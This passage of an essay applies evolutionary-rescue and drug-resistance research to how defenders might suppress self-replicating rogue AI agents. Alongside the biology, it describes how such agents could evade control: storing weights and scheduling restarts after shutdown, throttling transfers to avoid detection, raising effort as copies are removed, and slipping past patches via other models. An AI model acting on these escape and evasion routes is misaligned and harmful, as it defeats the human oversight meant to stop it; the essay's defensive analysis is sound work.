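A rescued population follows a U-shaped curve, because the ordinary copies disappear while the variant is still too rare to replace them. For rescue by a new mutation, Orr and Unckless's results put the lowest point of the average curve at

generations to the lowest point = ln(2sN₀) ÷ s, where s = g + r

In the 5% takedown, s is 0.15 and the population reaches its lowest point, roughly 1,000 copies, after about 53 generations. That takes nearly two months at one generation per day, or two days at 54 minutes per generation. Defenders would have seen the population shrink by 90%, but about a third of the remaining copies would be the variant, and the total would start to rise. A falling count is therefore poor evidence that a takedown is working. Defenders would learn more by checking whether any group of related copies is growing.

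Cooperation makes rescue harder. In *Positive interactions within and between populations decrease the likelihood of evolutionary rescue*, simulated populations that need a minimum number of cooperating members survive only if an adapted variant arises within a limited time. That time equals how long the old population takes to fall to the minimum, minus how long the variant takes to grow large enough. If it is zero, no mutation rate can save the population.

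With a critical size of 463, the 5% takedown shrinks the population to that size after about 60 generations. A variant growing by 10% per generation needs about 64 generations to get from one copy to 463, so even this slow takedown would leave a new variant too little time. This no longer holds if the variant can cooperate with the remaining ordinary copies or send them its solution.

### Tests in yeast and bacteria

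Graham Bell and Andrew Gonzalez tested rescue in 2009 by moving yeast populations into salt concentrations that normally kill them. The populations crashed, and some then recovered as resistant cells took over. Large populations recovered more often than small ones, as the theory predicts.

*Evolutionary rescue in populations of Pseudomonas fluorescens across an antibiotic gradient* (Ramsayer, Kaltz and Hochberg, 2013) describes a similar test on hundreds of bacterial populations at various doses of streptomycin. Population size and initial genetic diversity both influenced survival. All treated populations declined at first, and those that declined least were the most likely to recover. These experiments support the direction of each effect in the formula. Orr and Unckless wrote in 2014 that testing their finer predictions, such as the depth of the U-shaped curve, would require more replicate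 populations.

### When conditions worsen gradually

The rescue formula describes one sudden change, but defenders may instead tighten a filter a little every day, so that the best behaviour for a copy keeps changing. For example, the best number of messages to send per hour might fall steadily. In 1993, Michael Lynch and Russell Lande calculated how fast the best behaviour can change before a population falls too far behind to survive. Reinhard Bürger and Lynch extended the theory in 1995.

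The average copy trails the target by some distance L, called the lag. A larger lag makes selection stronger, so the average moves faster:

speed of adaptation = VγL ÷ T

V is the inherited variance of the trait, γ is the strength of selection and T is the generation time. The lag stops growing when this speed equals the speed of the target. But a lag also costs the population γL²/2T of its growth rate, and the population shrinks once this cost exceeds r_max, the growth rate of a perfectly adapted population. Setting the two equal gives the fastest target the population can follow:

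critical rate = V × √(2γr_max ÷ T)

Chevin, Lande and Mace (2010), in *Adaptation, Plasticity, and Extinction in a Changing Environment*, added generation time (T) to the theory. T affects the critical rate, the fastest change a population can survive, both directly and through the maximum growth rate per day (r_max), which is roughly inversely proportional to T. The critical rate per day is then also roughly inversely proportional to T, so a lineage that copies itself 27 times as fast can follow a target that moves about 27 times as fast.

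They also added plasticity, the adjustment that individuals make during their own lives. The closest counterpart in an AI agent is reasoning round an obstacle at run time. If each copy makes half of the required adjustment, evolution has to supply only the other half, and the population can survive change that is twice as fast. Plasticity can use up resources, though, and reasoning on a slow TV box certainly does.

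### How fast a target can a population follow?

Bürger and Lynch thought that most populations could keep up with a target moving by at most about 10% of a standard deviation of the trait per generation, and perhaps only 1%. Pagel, Gardner and Meade (2025), in *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change*, simulated about 120,000 populations of 1,000 individuals, with characteristics taken from wild species. Only 5% of them kept up for 240,000 generations, and the median rate of change among these was 3% of a standard deviation per generation, near the lower end of Bürger and Lynch's range. Even this may be too high for a typical population, because the survivors had about twice the usual supply of new variation.

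If an AI lineage could also adapt by 3% of a standard deviation per generation, it would move 0.9 standard deviations in a 30-day countermeasure cycle at one generation per day, and 24 at one generation every 54 minutes. A defence that shifted the target by two standard deviations a month would change faster than the lineage could adapt at the slower rate, but not at the faster one.

Asexual populations, whose members do not exchange genes, may do worse than the standard theory predicts. *Failure of the fittest* (Hall, Forien and colleagues, 2026) reports that simulated asexual populations suddenly collapsed at rates of environmental change that the theory predicted they would survive. All later members of such a population descend from its few best-adapted individuals. When the ideal set of traits changes too fast, no individual has it any more, and the whole population descends from a second-best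 ancestor.

For small mutations, the speed at which the best-adapted type disappears is roughly √(σ ln K) times the speed that should cause extinction in an infinite population. K is the number of individuals the environment can support, and σ is the typical mutation size, on a scale where an individual 1.4 units from the target dies as fast as it reproduces. With a σ of 0.01 and a K of 10,000, the ratio is 0.30. Increasing K to a million raises it only to 0.37, so extra copies help very little.

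Larger mutations help much more. With a K of 10,000 and a σ above about 0.11, the ordinary lag would cause extinction before the best-adapted type disappeared, so the standard limit applies again. When mutations are rarer but larger, a single mutation can make an ordinary individual better adapted than the current best, so the population no longer depends on its few best-adapted members. Garnier, Cotto and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptation to a changing environment*, also found that asexual populations cope better with fast change if a few of their mutations are unusually large. Agents can rewrite a whole prompt, switch to another model or exchange solutions, so dependence on the best-adapted few probably wouldn't hold them back for long.

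In the standard theory, selection grows stronger as a population lags further behind its target. Garnier and colleagues confirmed that a population can also collapse if selection instead weakens far from the target, because a population that falls behind then benefits less and less from small improvements and never catches up. This fits software better, since partial success against many defences brings no benefit. For example, a copy that can almost break into a patched server gains nothing from a small improvement if it still can't get in.

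### E. coli under a rising dose

Haley Lindsey, Benjamin Kerr and colleagues tested in 2013 whether the speed of change affects survival when the final conditions are the same. As described in Macmillan's textbook exercise *Apply What You've Learned*, they grew 1,255 populations of *E. coli* and raised the dose of the antibiotic rifampicin to the same maximum in all of them. Some populations got the maximum after their first transfer to fresh medium, others halfway through the experiment, and the rest only at the end. Sudden exposure caused more extinctions than gradual exposure. Part of the difference may come from the gradual group spending less time at the full dose.

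One reason is that more bacteria survive when the rise is slow, so more mutations occur. Marrec and Bitbol (2020) reach a matching theoretical result in *Adapt or perish*. When conditions deteriorate more slowly, a smaller population or a lower mutation rate is enough for rescue.

Lindsey and colleagues found a second reason, which the University of Washington's *Mutant champions save imperiled species from almost certain extinction* (2013) explains. They engineered bacteria with single mutations from the survivors and found that some of these mutations helped only at low doses. Those mutations could not save a population from the full dose on their own, but they made it possible for a second mutation to do so. Populations exposed to the full dose immediately could not adapt in these two steps.

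The effect can be very large. Suppose a rescuing variant needs two changes, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of arising per copy per generation. In a population of 10,000 that halves every generation, the chance that both ever arise together is about 1 in 5,000. If a gradual change first lets one of them spread to all 10,000 copies, the other arises about once per generation.

Installing a patch slowly is only partly like raising a dose slowly. If 5% of machines get the patch each day, the AI population stays large for longer and has more chances to find a way round the patch. But each machine is either patched or not, so there may be no weaker version of the defence that a first change could overcome. Defenders do create weaker versions when they tighten a filter in stages.

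### Where software breaks the assumptions

Orr and Unckless assume that the mutation rate stays the same during the decline. An agent that notices other copies disappearing could spend more of its computing power on finding a solution, which would raise u just as N falls. In the fast takedown, a tenfold increase in u would raise the chance of rescue from 33% to 98%. Copies that have no contact with each other might not notice the decline before they are removed too.

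The formula also assumes that each copy survives or fails independently of the others. Takedowns often break this assumption in a way that helps defenders. When a cloud provider closes an account, every copy on it stops, so ten resistant copies on one account may have little more chance of survival than one.

Another assumption is that conditions stay the same after the initial change. Defenders may discover the rescuing variant while it is still rare and block it too, so it also has to spread faster than they can respond again. But as ordinary copies disappear, the variant can take over the machines they were using, unless defenders have also patched those machines.

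The biggest difference is that an AI population can restart after every running copy has stopped. An agent can leave its weights, code and notes in storage and schedule a restart, whereas a bacterial population with no living cells is gone. Such a lineage would be extinct under the theory, which counts only running copies. A stored copy cannot adapt while it is inactive, but it can restart after defenders have stopped looking, and it can do so with a newer public model.

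## How soon have microbes and pests become resistant?

Doctors and farmers have used new chemicals against microbes and pests for more than a century, and have often recorded how long each one worked. The table lists ten cases. The dates for antibiotics come from the US public health agency CDC (2019), except those for linezolid, which come from *Derivation of a Precise and Consistent Timeline for Antibiotic Development* (Stennett, Back and Race, 2022).

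| Treatment | Introduced | First resistance | Gap in years | What became resistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penicillin | 1941 | 1942 | 1 | *Staphylococcus aureus* |
| Vancomycin | 1958 | 1988 | 30 | *Enterococcus faecium* |
| Methicillin | 1960 | 1960 | 0 | *Staphylococcus aureus* |
| Linezolid | 1999 | 2001 | 2 | Bacteria (first report for the drug's class) |
| Ceftazidime-avibactam | 2015 | 2015 | 0 | *Klebsiella pneumoniae* |
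| Zidovudine | 1987 | 1989 | 2 | HIV |
| Lamivudine | 1995 | 1995 | 0 | HIV |
| DDT (insecticide) | About 1942 | 1947 | About 5 | Housefly |
| Glyphosate (herbicide) | 1974 | 1996 | 22 | Rigid ryegrass |
| Bt maize with the protein Cry3Bb1 | 2003 | 2009 | 6 | Western corn rootworm |

Bt maize carries a bacterial gene for a protein that kills certain insects. In six of the ten cases, resistance appeared within two years, but these are well-known examples and may not be typical. Stennett and colleagues searched the literature for all 38 classes of antibiotic in clinical use and found a date of first resistance for 36. Nobody has found an infection resistant to the other two. The gaps in their table range from 0 to 52 years, with a median of 4, and nine are ten years or longer.

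### What "first resistance" leaves out

The gap for penicillin depends on what counts as resistance. *Brief Overview of Approaches and Challenges in New Antibiotic Development* notes that researchers found an enzyme that destroys penicillin in *E. coli* in 1940, before the drug's release. CDC's date is 1942, when four *S. aureus* strains from patients were resistant. Stennett and colleagues give 1945. Only six years after penicillin's introduction, most *S. aureus* samples in British hospitals were resistant, according to Kennedy and Read (2017) in *Why does drug resistance readily evolve but vaccine resistance does not?*

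A first case of resistance doesn't always lead to widespread treatment failure. Vancomycin-resistant *S. aureus* appeared in the United States in 2002. By 2019 the country had recorded only 14 cases, with no known spread between patients, and CDC took it off its list of threats. How soon resistance appears also depends on the species. Penicillin resistance appeared in *Streptococcus pneumoniae* 25 years later than in *S. aureus*, and penicillin-destroying gonorrhoea bacteria appeared nine years after that.

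The date of a first report also depends on how hard people look for resistance. Sulfones, used mainly against leprosy, have a gap of 20 years in Stennett and colleagues' table, partly because they act so weakly on the leprosy bacterium that resistance was difficult to prove. The median gap is 4.5 years for the twelve classes that doctors first used before 1950 and 2.5 years for the eight first used after 1980. This may be because bacteria now become resistant to new drugs faster or because laboratories notice resistance sooner. According to the World Health Organization's *More countries have antimicrobial resistance plans but patients still lack testing* (2026), only 36% of countries had a national reference laboratory equipped to test for resistance in selected bacteria and fungi.

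Resistance can also be older than the treatment. CDC dates resistance to the antifungal drug fluconazole to 1988, two years before US regulators approved it. Genes for vancomycin resistance also existed before the drug was used, and the 30 years before resistance was reported were mostly the time the genes took to reach a dangerous species and come to a doctor's attention. Vancomycin binds to a part of the cell wall that no single gene encodes, so bacteria can't easily escape it by mutating its target. Disease-causing bacteria instead acquired resistance genes from the microbes that make this kind of antibiotic, which need protection from their own product.

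### How far resistance has spread

Resistance usually takes much longer to become common than to appear. WHO's *Global antibiotic resistance surveillance report 2025* (2025) has the most extensive figures, based on more than 23 million confirmed infections from 110 countries. About one in six infections was resistant in 2023. PAHO's *WHO warns of widespread resistance to common antibiotics worldwide* (2025) reports that the share was one in three in South-East Asia and the eastern Mediterranean and one in seven in the Americas. More than 40% of *E. coli* and 55% of *K. pneumoniae* were resistant to third-generation cephalosporins, the first-choice drugs for serious infections with these bacteria.

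Between 2018 and 2023, resistance rose for over 40% of the antibiotics that WHO monitored, by an average of 5% to 15% a year. WHO could follow trends for only 16 combinations of infection, microbe and drug, and 48% of countries sent no data in 2023. In Europe, infections with resistant *K. pneumoniae* rose 72% between 2019 and 2025, according to Global Issues' *Patients running out of options as antibiotics stop working against common infections* (2026), but bloodstream infections with resistant *Acinetobacter* have almost halved since 2021. Resistance can also decline over longer periods, as in the United States, where cases of methicillin-resistant *S. aureus* in hospital patients fell by 19% between 2012 and 2017.

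*Advancements in alternative approaches to address antimicrobial resistance in bacterial pneumonia* estimates that 4.71 million deaths in 2021 were linked to resistant bacteria, and that resistance directly caused 1.14 million of them.

Selection for resistance is weak across a whole bacterial population. If the resistant share grows from 10% to 11% in a year, the selection coefficient is about 0.0003 per generation, assuming one bacterial generation per day. Resistance gives a bacterium an enormous advantage inside a treated patient, but most bacteria are not in treated patients at any given time, and resistance may be a disadvantage elsewhere.

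### What happens under constant exposure

When nearly every individual is exposed to a drug, resistance can evolve in days. In 2016 Michael Baym, Roy Kishony and colleagues demonstrated this with *E. coli* on a plate 120 centimetres long and 60 wide, divided into bands with increasing concentrations of the antibiotic trimethoprim. The first band with the drug had a concentration slightly above what ordinary *E. coli* can survive, and the strongest had about a thousand times that concentration.

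The bacteria started in a band without the drug. *In Vitro Resistance-Predicting Studies and In Vitro Resistance-Related Parameters* explains that they used up the food there, and only resistant mutants could then swim into the next band, where there was more. Mutants reached the band with the highest drug concentration in less than two weeks. Some of the most resistant bacteria were trapped behind less resistant ones that had already taken the space ahead. A well-adapted AI copy could get stuck in the same way if other copies already occupied all the machines it could reach.

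A later experiment of the same kind, reported in *Beta-lactamase dependent and independent evolutionary paths to high-level ampicillin resistance*, used ampicillin. The concentration rose fivefold at each step, from 4.8 to 600 micrograms per millilitre, and *E. coli* reached the last band within nine days. Some of the bacteria could then survive more than 400 times the dose that had stopped their ancestor. If the cells at the front divided once an hour, nine days would be 216 generations. An AI lineage would take about eight days to go through that many at 54 minutes per generation, or about seven months at one day per generation.

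Both plates made adaptation easier by exposing the microbes to weaker doses before the strongest one. They also held far more individuals than any likely population of AI copies would.

Insects can become resistant within a few generations. In *Insecticide Resistance Evolution Negatively Affects the Fitness of Aphis gossypii Glover*, researchers exposed cotton aphids to one of three insecticides for 48 hours in each of ten generations. By the end, the dose needed to kill half the aphids had risen 105-fold to 159-fold, depending on the insecticide. In the field, Colorado potato beetles on Long Island became resistant to neonicotinoids within two years of the insecticides' release, according to *Insights into the Use of Eco-Friendly Synergists in Resistance Management*. The western corn rootworm, which has one generation a year, became resistant to Bt maize within six generations.

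*Pesticide durability and the evolution of resistance* (Brevik and colleagues, 2018) analysed a database of resistance reports from insects and related pests. The median time from an insecticide's introduction to the first report of resistance was 66 generations, with a 95% confidence interval of 60 to 78. HIV took about as many generations to resist zidovudine in individual patients. In 1989 Brendan Larder, Graham Darby and Douglas Richman found that most virus samples from patients treated for at least six months had become less sensitive to the drug. Six months is about 70 generations at the 2.6 days per generation that Alan Perelson and colleagues estimated in 1996.

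| Case | Generations | The same number at 54 minutes each | At 1 day each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rootworm and Bt maize | 6 or fewer | 5 hours | 6 days |
| Aphids in the laboratory | 10 | 9 hours | 10 days |
| Insecticides in the field (median) | 66 | 2.5 days | 66 days |
| HIV and zidovudine | About 70 | 2.6 days | 70 days |

The last two columns only convert units and do not predict how long a defence against AI would last. At the median of 66 generations, a lineage with one-day generations would take 66 days to become resistant, which is longer than a 30-day countermeasure cycle. A lineage with 54-minute generations would take about two and a half days. The insect figure includes the time before farmers used a product widely and the time before anyone reported a failure, so pests exposed from the start might need fewer generations.

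### Why vaccines have lasted longer

Vaccines also put microbes under strong pressure to change, yet most human vaccines still work after decades. David Kennedy and Andrew Read attribute this to two differences between vaccines and drugs.

Most vaccines act before an infection has grown, whereas patients usually take a drug after they fall ill, when the microbes are already numerous, varied and able to infect other people. In rodents, vaccination against tuberculosis reduced the peak number of bacteria by a factor of 100 to 100,000. Fewer microbes produce fewer mutants, and any that arise are less likely to reach another host.

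Vaccines also train the immune system to attack many targets at once, while a drug often blocks a single step in a microbe's chemistry. After a tetanus booster, a healthy person may have about 100 different antibodies against the tetanus toxin. A microbe that changes one target can still be attacked through the others. Different people also make different antibodies, so a change that helps a microbe in one person may not help it in the next.

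The rescue formula from the previous section shows how strongly the two effects combine. The table compares that section's fast takedown of 10,000 copies with two other defences. One acts when there are only 100 copies. A copy can escape the other only by making two independent changes at once, each with a chance of 1 in 10,000.

| Copies when the defence starts | Chance of rescue if one change is enough | If two changes are needed |
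|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 33% | 1 in 25,000 |
| 100 | 0.4% | 1 in 2.5 million |

These numbers hold only if changes arise at random and no copy is already resistant. An AI agent that understood both obstacles could make both changes in one edit, so a second target would protect defenders less than the table suggests.

Comparisons within the same species are evidence that attacking multiple targets slows resistance. Measles virus and poliovirus have not evolved resistance to their vaccines, but in the laboratory both readily escape single antibodies. *Resistance to bio-insecticides or how to enhance their sustainability* reports a similar pattern in aphids. After 40 generations, aphids treated with neem oil, which contains many active compounds, had no resistance, while those treated with one purified compound from the oil were nine times as resistant as untreated aphids.

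The exceptions also fit the theory. Vaccines against Marek's disease, a viral illness of chickens, prevented symptoms but let the virus multiply and spread, and the virus evolved to overcome two generations of them. Security software that limits the damage an AI agent does, but doesn't stop it from copying itself, would give it the same chance to evolve around the defence. The hepatitis B vaccine relies almost entirely on one small target, and any of several single mutations can evade it. In farmed salmon and trout, a bacterium escaped a vaccine with several targets through a single mutation that removed many of them at once, and it did so in four separate lineages. Several layers of defence therefore help only if no single change can get past them all.

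The surviving vaccines may be a biased sample, as Kennedy and Read accept. Researchers have struggled to make vaccines against HIV and malaria because those microbes vary so much, and manufacturers have to keep updating influenza vaccines. This bias probably makes the contrast between vaccines and drugs look larger than it is, but it can't explain why measles virus escapes a single antibody and not the vaccine.

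Kennedy and Read exclude cases in which a vaccine covers only some strains and others that were already common replace them. This is a more serious limitation for software, because published AI models already provide many such alternatives. Installing a patch before any copy arrives resembles vaccination in its timing, but it won't stop agents that have another way in, and these may already be common. Once resistance exists, preventive treatment can even help it spread by removing competitors that aren't resistant.

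### Which causes can be estimated for software?

The gaps vary so widely partly because their causes multiply. If no resistant variant exists when a defence starts, the average wait for a lasting one is roughly

generations = 1 ÷ (N × u × π)

N is the population size, u is the chance that a new copy carries a resistant change, and π is the chance that the change survives early loss. If N and u are each 100 times smaller, the wait for resistance is 10,000 times longer. If a resistant variant already exists, there is no wait. Multiplying the number of generations by the generation time gives the wait in hours or years. The first report comes later, by however long people take to notice the resistance.

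For rogue AI, hardware sets an upper limit on N. We earlier estimated about 130,000 copies for a botnet of TV boxes, while one of Lenski's flasks holds about 500 million bacteria. If π is equal, each new AI copy would have to be about 3,800 times as likely as a bacterium to carry a useful change for the waiting time to be the same. Agents that deliberately edit their own files may well exceed that ratio. The actual number of copies is harder to find than the limit, because some would be hidden.

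Before defenders introduce a defence, they can estimate how much resistance to it already exists by testing it against published models. Suppose they test 300 models and none gets past it. If the models fail independently, defenders can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of similar models would succeed. But if the 300 belong to five families whose members all fail together, the test is only five independent trials, and the true share could be as high as 45%. Testing models alone would also miss resistance that comes from a different scaffold or set of notes.

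The strength of selection is the easiest of these causes to measure. Researchers could use an isolated network like the one Guan and colleagues built for their worm. They could release the same agents into it with and without the defence, and count the surviving copies of each variant. They would also need to know how many real machines have the defence. In the first section's filter example, if copies land on machines at random, the quieter variant's advantage depends on the share of machines that have the filter, as follows.

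| Machines with the filter | Average fitness of ordinary copies | Average fitness of the variant | Selection coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 1.8 | 0.18 |
| 10% | 1.4 | 1.77 | 0.23 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.65 | 0.50 |
| All | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

The chance of a useful change, u, is much harder to estimate for agents that reason about what to alter than for microbes. Biologists can count resistant mutants in a culture and expect a similar rate next year. A laboratory could give many agents an unfamiliar defence and count how many produce a copy that gets past it, but the result would apply only to that defence and that model, and a better model might be released within weeks.

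## What slows the evolution of resistance?

Doctors and farmers can slow resistance by stopping use of a drug, combining it with others, leaving some pests untreated or changing the dose. Each method relies on facts about how microbes or insects reproduce, and some of these facts don't hold for copied software.

### The cost of resistance

A change that protects a microbe from a drug often harms it when the drug is absent. This harm, measured against otherwise identical microbes without the change, is the fitness cost of resistance. Many antibiotics act on something the cell needs, such as the machinery that makes proteins. A mutation that stops the drug from binding to that machinery can also make the machinery work less well.

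*The fitness costs of antibiotic resistance mutations* (Melnyk, Wong and Kassen, 2014) combined 24 studies that grew resistant and sensitive bacteria together without the drug and measured which became more common. The 179 resistance mutations reduced fitness by an average of 12%. Mutations that gave more resistance tended to reduce fitness more, but the level of resistance explained only 23% of the variation. Mutations that gave resistance to one drug, trimethoprim, increased fitness on average even without the drug. *The genetic basis of the fitness costs of antimicrobial resistance* (Vogwill and MacLean, 2014) found that resistance mutations in a bacterium's own chromosome reduced fitness more on average than resistance acquired on a plasmid.

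Stopping a drug can restore sensitivity if resistant variants leave fewer descendants than sensitive ones once the drug is gone. If a resistant variant leaves 12% fewer per generation, its share of the population falls from 99% to 1% in about 72 generations. After China banned the antibiotic colistin from animal feed in 2017, resistance in human samples of *E. coli* fell from 19% to 5%, according to *Reversion is most likely under high mutation supply*. But Melnyk and colleagues cite cases in which resistant bacteria stayed common, or became more common, after doctors cut back on a drug.

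### Why resistance outlasts the drug

One reason resistance can persist without antibiotics is compensatory evolution, in which later mutations restore the fitness lost to resistance without removing the resistance itself. Schrag and Perrot showed in 1996 that streptomycin-resistant *E. coli* grown without streptomycin regained much of their lost fitness and stayed resistant. In a 2010 review, Andersson and Hughes concluded that if people used fewer antibiotics, resistance in whole communities would decline only slowly.

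Compensation for resistance's fitness disadvantage usually happens before a return to the original state because only one exact mutation restores the original gene, while changes in many places may reduce the disadvantage. If there are 20 equally likely compensating mutations for each one that restores the gene, compensation comes first about 95% of the time. If compensation reduces the disadvantage from 12% to 1%, resistance takes about 910 generations instead of 72 to fall from 99% to 1% of the population. *Beyond the Resistome*, a 2025 review, reports that resistance can stop reducing fitness within a few hundred generations.

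Some resistant bacteria become sensitive to a drug again without restoring the original gene. *Rapid decline of bacterial drug-resistance in an antibiotic-free environment through phenotypic reversion* describes cases in which further mutations removed both the resistance and the fitness disadvantage it caused. It also notes that most earlier experiments used bacteria with a single resistance mutation, while resistant bacteria from patients usually have several.

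Co-selection also helps resistance persist. Genes for resistance to several drugs often sit on the same plasmid, so continued use of one drug preserves resistance to the others. Melnyk and colleagues think co-selection and compensation explain lasting resistance better than mutations that don't reduce fitness, since few of the mutations in their data were of that kind.

### Three drugs at once

Combination therapy uses several drugs together so that a microbe needs several changes to survive. HIV is the best-known example. An untreated person produces up to ten billion new virus particles a day, according to *Comparison of the Mechanisms of Drug Resistance*. Perelson and Ribeiro (2013), in *Modeling the within-host dynamics of HIV infection*, put the error rate at about 3 per 100,000 sites each time the virus copies its genes. Multiplying the two gives 300,000 particles a day with any given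 single mutation. A particle with three given mutations requires three errors in one copying, so the expected number is

10,000,000,000 × (3 ÷ 100,000)³ ≈ 0.00027 per day

or about one in ten years. Even this is probably too high. The errors occur mainly when the virus enters a cell and copies its RNA into DNA, and Perelson and Ribeiro estimate that only about 100 million cells become infected each day. Each infected cell then releases many particles with much the same genes.

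| Mutations needed at once | Counting 10 billion particles a day | Counting 100 million infected cells a day |
|---|---|---|
| One | 300,000 a day | 3,000 a day |
| Two | 9 a day | One every 11 days |
| Three | One in 10 years | One in 1,000 years |

The arithmetic matters only if a virus with fewer than three mutations can't grow. *Understanding patterns of HIV multi-drug resistance* (Feder, Harper and colleagues, 2021) explains why doctors expected that it couldn't. Each drug alone is enough to make an infected cell infect, on average, fewer than one other cell. A virus that resists one drug therefore still declines under the other two, unless its mutation also protects it against them.

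Combination therapy has been very successful against HIV. In the trials collected in *More effective drugs lead to harder selective sweeps* (Feder, Rhee and colleagues, 2016), only 5% of patients on zidovudine alone had the virus under control after a year, compared with 100% on one three-drug combination. A patient's chance of developing resistance in a year of treatment fell from over 80% in the early 1990s to under 10% in the early 2010s, according to *The clarifying role of time series data in the population genetics*.

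*HIV-1 virologic failure in the RESINA cohort* (Gliga, Böhm and colleagues, 2025) followed 5,136 patients in Germany. Treatment failed in 4.7% of those who started between 2001 and 2007, 2.6% of those who started between 2008 and 2013, and 1.7% of those who started later. Earlier patients had more years in which treatment could fail, which may account for part of the difference. Of the 139 patients whose treatment failed, only 36 had resistant virus, while 83 had paused treatment or missed appointments.

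### How combinations fail

Resistance to three drugs can still evolve one step at a time. In a trial that Feder, Harper and colleagues reanalysed, 327 patients took lamivudine, stavudine and nelfinavir. Within two years, 79 (24%) had resistant virus, but only eight had virus that resisted all three drugs. In 35 patients, the virus resisted only lamivudine. The other two drugs must therefore have been too weak at some times or in some places to stop a virus with a single mutation.

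A missed dose can leave one drug acting alone for a time. Nelfinavir and stavudine lose most of their effect within a day, whereas lamivudine lasts longer. Lamivudine also reaches the brain better than the other two, so it can end up acting alone there. In both cases, the virus first becomes resistant to the drug that lasts longest or spreads furthest, and the remedy is to improve the other drugs. Boosted lopinavir lasts longer than nelfinavir and spreads further. When doctors gave it to a similar group in place of nelfinavir, resistance fell to 6%.

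Feder and colleagues simulated both explanations, and neither fully matched what happened in real patients. With missed doses, 95% of simulated patients who avoided resistance in the first year kept the virus suppressed for all ten years, but real patients continued to develop resistance after five years or more. Simulating uneven drug levels in the body reproduced this continuing risk, but only for lamivudine.

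Combinations also fail when one mutation protects against two of the drugs, which is called cross-resistance. The most common lamivudine mutation, for example, gives some resistance to abacavir. Adding drugs one at a time causes a similar problem. If most of the virus already resists the first drug when a patient starts the second, the virus needs only one new mutation. By the count of infected cells, that mutation arises 3,000 times a day.

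### High doses and refuges for Bt crops

Farmers who grow insect-killing Bt crops use a method that depends on how insects inherit resistance. An insect has two copies of each gene, one from each parent. Resistance is recessive if an insect needs two resistant copies to survive, and dominant if one is enough.

Suppose that one gene copy in 1,000 is resistant. About two insects in 1,000 then have one resistant copy, but only one in a million has two. The strategy works in four steps:

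1. The crop makes enough of the protein to kill insects with one resistant copy as well as those with none. Of a million insects on the crop, about one survives.
2. A nearby refuge of ordinary plants produces, say, 100,000 insects, nearly all without any resistant copy.
3. The survivor almost certainly mates with an insect from the refuge.
4. Each of their offspring inherits only one resistant copy and dies if it feeds on the Bt crop.

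Without the refuge, the few survivors could mate only with each other, and all their offspring would be resistant. The table shows how much the strategy depends on resistance being recessive, assuming that insects from the crop and the refuge mate at random and that resistance does not reduce their fitness.

| Inheritance | Insects that grow up in refuges | Resistant gene copies after one generation | Generations until half the gene copies are resistant |
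|---|---|---|---|
| Recessive | 1 in 11 | 0.101% | About 100 |
| Dominant | 1 in 11 | 1.1% | 4 |
| Dominant | 1 in 2 | 0.2% | 12 |

Developers knew this in advance. They chose proteins to which resistance was recessive and rare, and regulators required refuges, according to *Towards evolutionary predictions*.

The long-term record is mixed. *Global patterns of insect resistance to transgenic Bt crops* (Tabashnik, Fabrick and Carrière, 2023) covers 73 cases from the first 25 years of these crops, involving 24 pest species. Practical resistance, meaning resistance that makes a crop less useful in the field, rose from 3 cases in 2005 to 26 in 2020. The other 47 cases showed no evidence that the crops had become less effective.

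The evidence fits well with the theory that resistance evolves more slowly when it is recessive. Carrière and Tabashnik (2023), in *Fitness Costs and Incomplete Resistance Associated with Delayed Evolution of Practical Resistance*, cite a review of crops with a single Bt protein. Resistance was not recessive in any of the five cases of practical resistance, but it was recessive in six of the nine cases in which resistant insects remained rare. The evidence that fitness costs also delay resistance is weaker. Carrière and Tabashnik found an average fitness cost of 14% where practical resistance had evolved and 30% where it had not. The 30% figure leaves out a species with no measured cost, and including that species lowers the average to 21%. With or without it, the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

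Bt cotton has had very different results against the pink bollworm, a cotton pest, in three countries. The United States eradicated the pest with Bt cotton, releases of sterile moths and other measures, and Bt cotton has worked against it in China for more than 20 years (Fabrick, Li and colleagues, 2023, *Molecular Genetic Basis of Lab- and Field-Selected Bt Resistance in Pink Bollworm*). In India, where refuges were scarce, resistance is widespread even to cotton with two Bt proteins, according to *Global Patterns of Resistance to Bt Crops Highlighting Pink Bollworm* (2019). The three countries differ in more than their refuges, so the comparison at most suggests that refuges slow resistance.

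### The case against always using high doses

Doctors have long believed that high doses are the best protection against resistance. A high dose kills sensitive microbes before many of them can mutate, and it may also kill partly resistant ones. Troy Day and Andrew Read accept both points but add that a high dose also removes the competition from sensitive microbes, which hold back the resistant ones around them by using up food and provoking the immune system.

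Day and Read (2016), in *Does High-Dose Antimicrobial Chemotherapy Prevent the Evolution of Resistance?*, put the two effects into one formula:

chance of resistance ≈ 1 − e^(−(D + S)), with S = −n × ln(1 − π)

D, the risk from new resistant mutants, is the number that arise during treatment times the chance that each one survives and multiplies. S is the risk from the n resistant microbes present at the start, each of which has a chance π of multiplying. A high dose lowers the number of new mutants but raises the chance that each resistant microbe multiplies.

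Suppose 100 resistant mutants arise under a low dose, and competition leaves each with a 1% chance of surviving. Under a high dose only two arise, but each has an 18% chance.

| Resistant microbes at the start | Chance of resistance, low dose | Chance of resistance, high dose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 30% |
| 20 | 70% | 99% |

The high dose is better if no resistant microbes exist yet and worse if 20 already exist. Fast takedowns looked better in the rescue calculations for shrinking populations partly because those calculations left out this kind of competition.

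In Day and Read's model, resistance is most likely at an intermediate dose, so the best dose is either the highest a patient can tolerate or the lowest that still works. Which is better depends largely on whether the highest tolerable dose also suppresses the resistant strain. If it does, as with modern HIV combinations taken regularly, a high dose is best. In a simulation where it did not, the low dose was better.

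Many experiments have found the predicted peak at intermediate doses, and Day and Read cite several in which low doses prevented resistance better than high ones. In *How to Use a Chemotherapeutic Agent*, Hansen, Woods and Read (2017) calculated that containing an infection instead of trying to eliminate it can more than double the time until treatment fails, even if resistance doesn't slow the pathogen's growth. But containment works only in some situations, and the patient has to live with the infection.

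### What does evasion cost an AI agent?

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured the fitness cost of evasion in self-copying AI. In the Palisade and worm experiments, the copies had no active defences to evade. The closest measurement comes from Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market, where selection for short answers made agents less accurate, but that experiment did not involve evasion.

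Some drawbacks of resistance can be estimated. A copy that sent a 13-gigabyte model over a home connection at a tenth of the usual speed, to avoid notice, would need about 14 hours instead of 1.4. If its generation time was otherwise one day and each copy left 1.5 surviving copies, the delay would lower its growth from 50% to 30% a day. Its descendants' numbers would then shrink relative to those of faster copies by about 13% a day, which is close to the average loss of fitness from resistance in bacteria.

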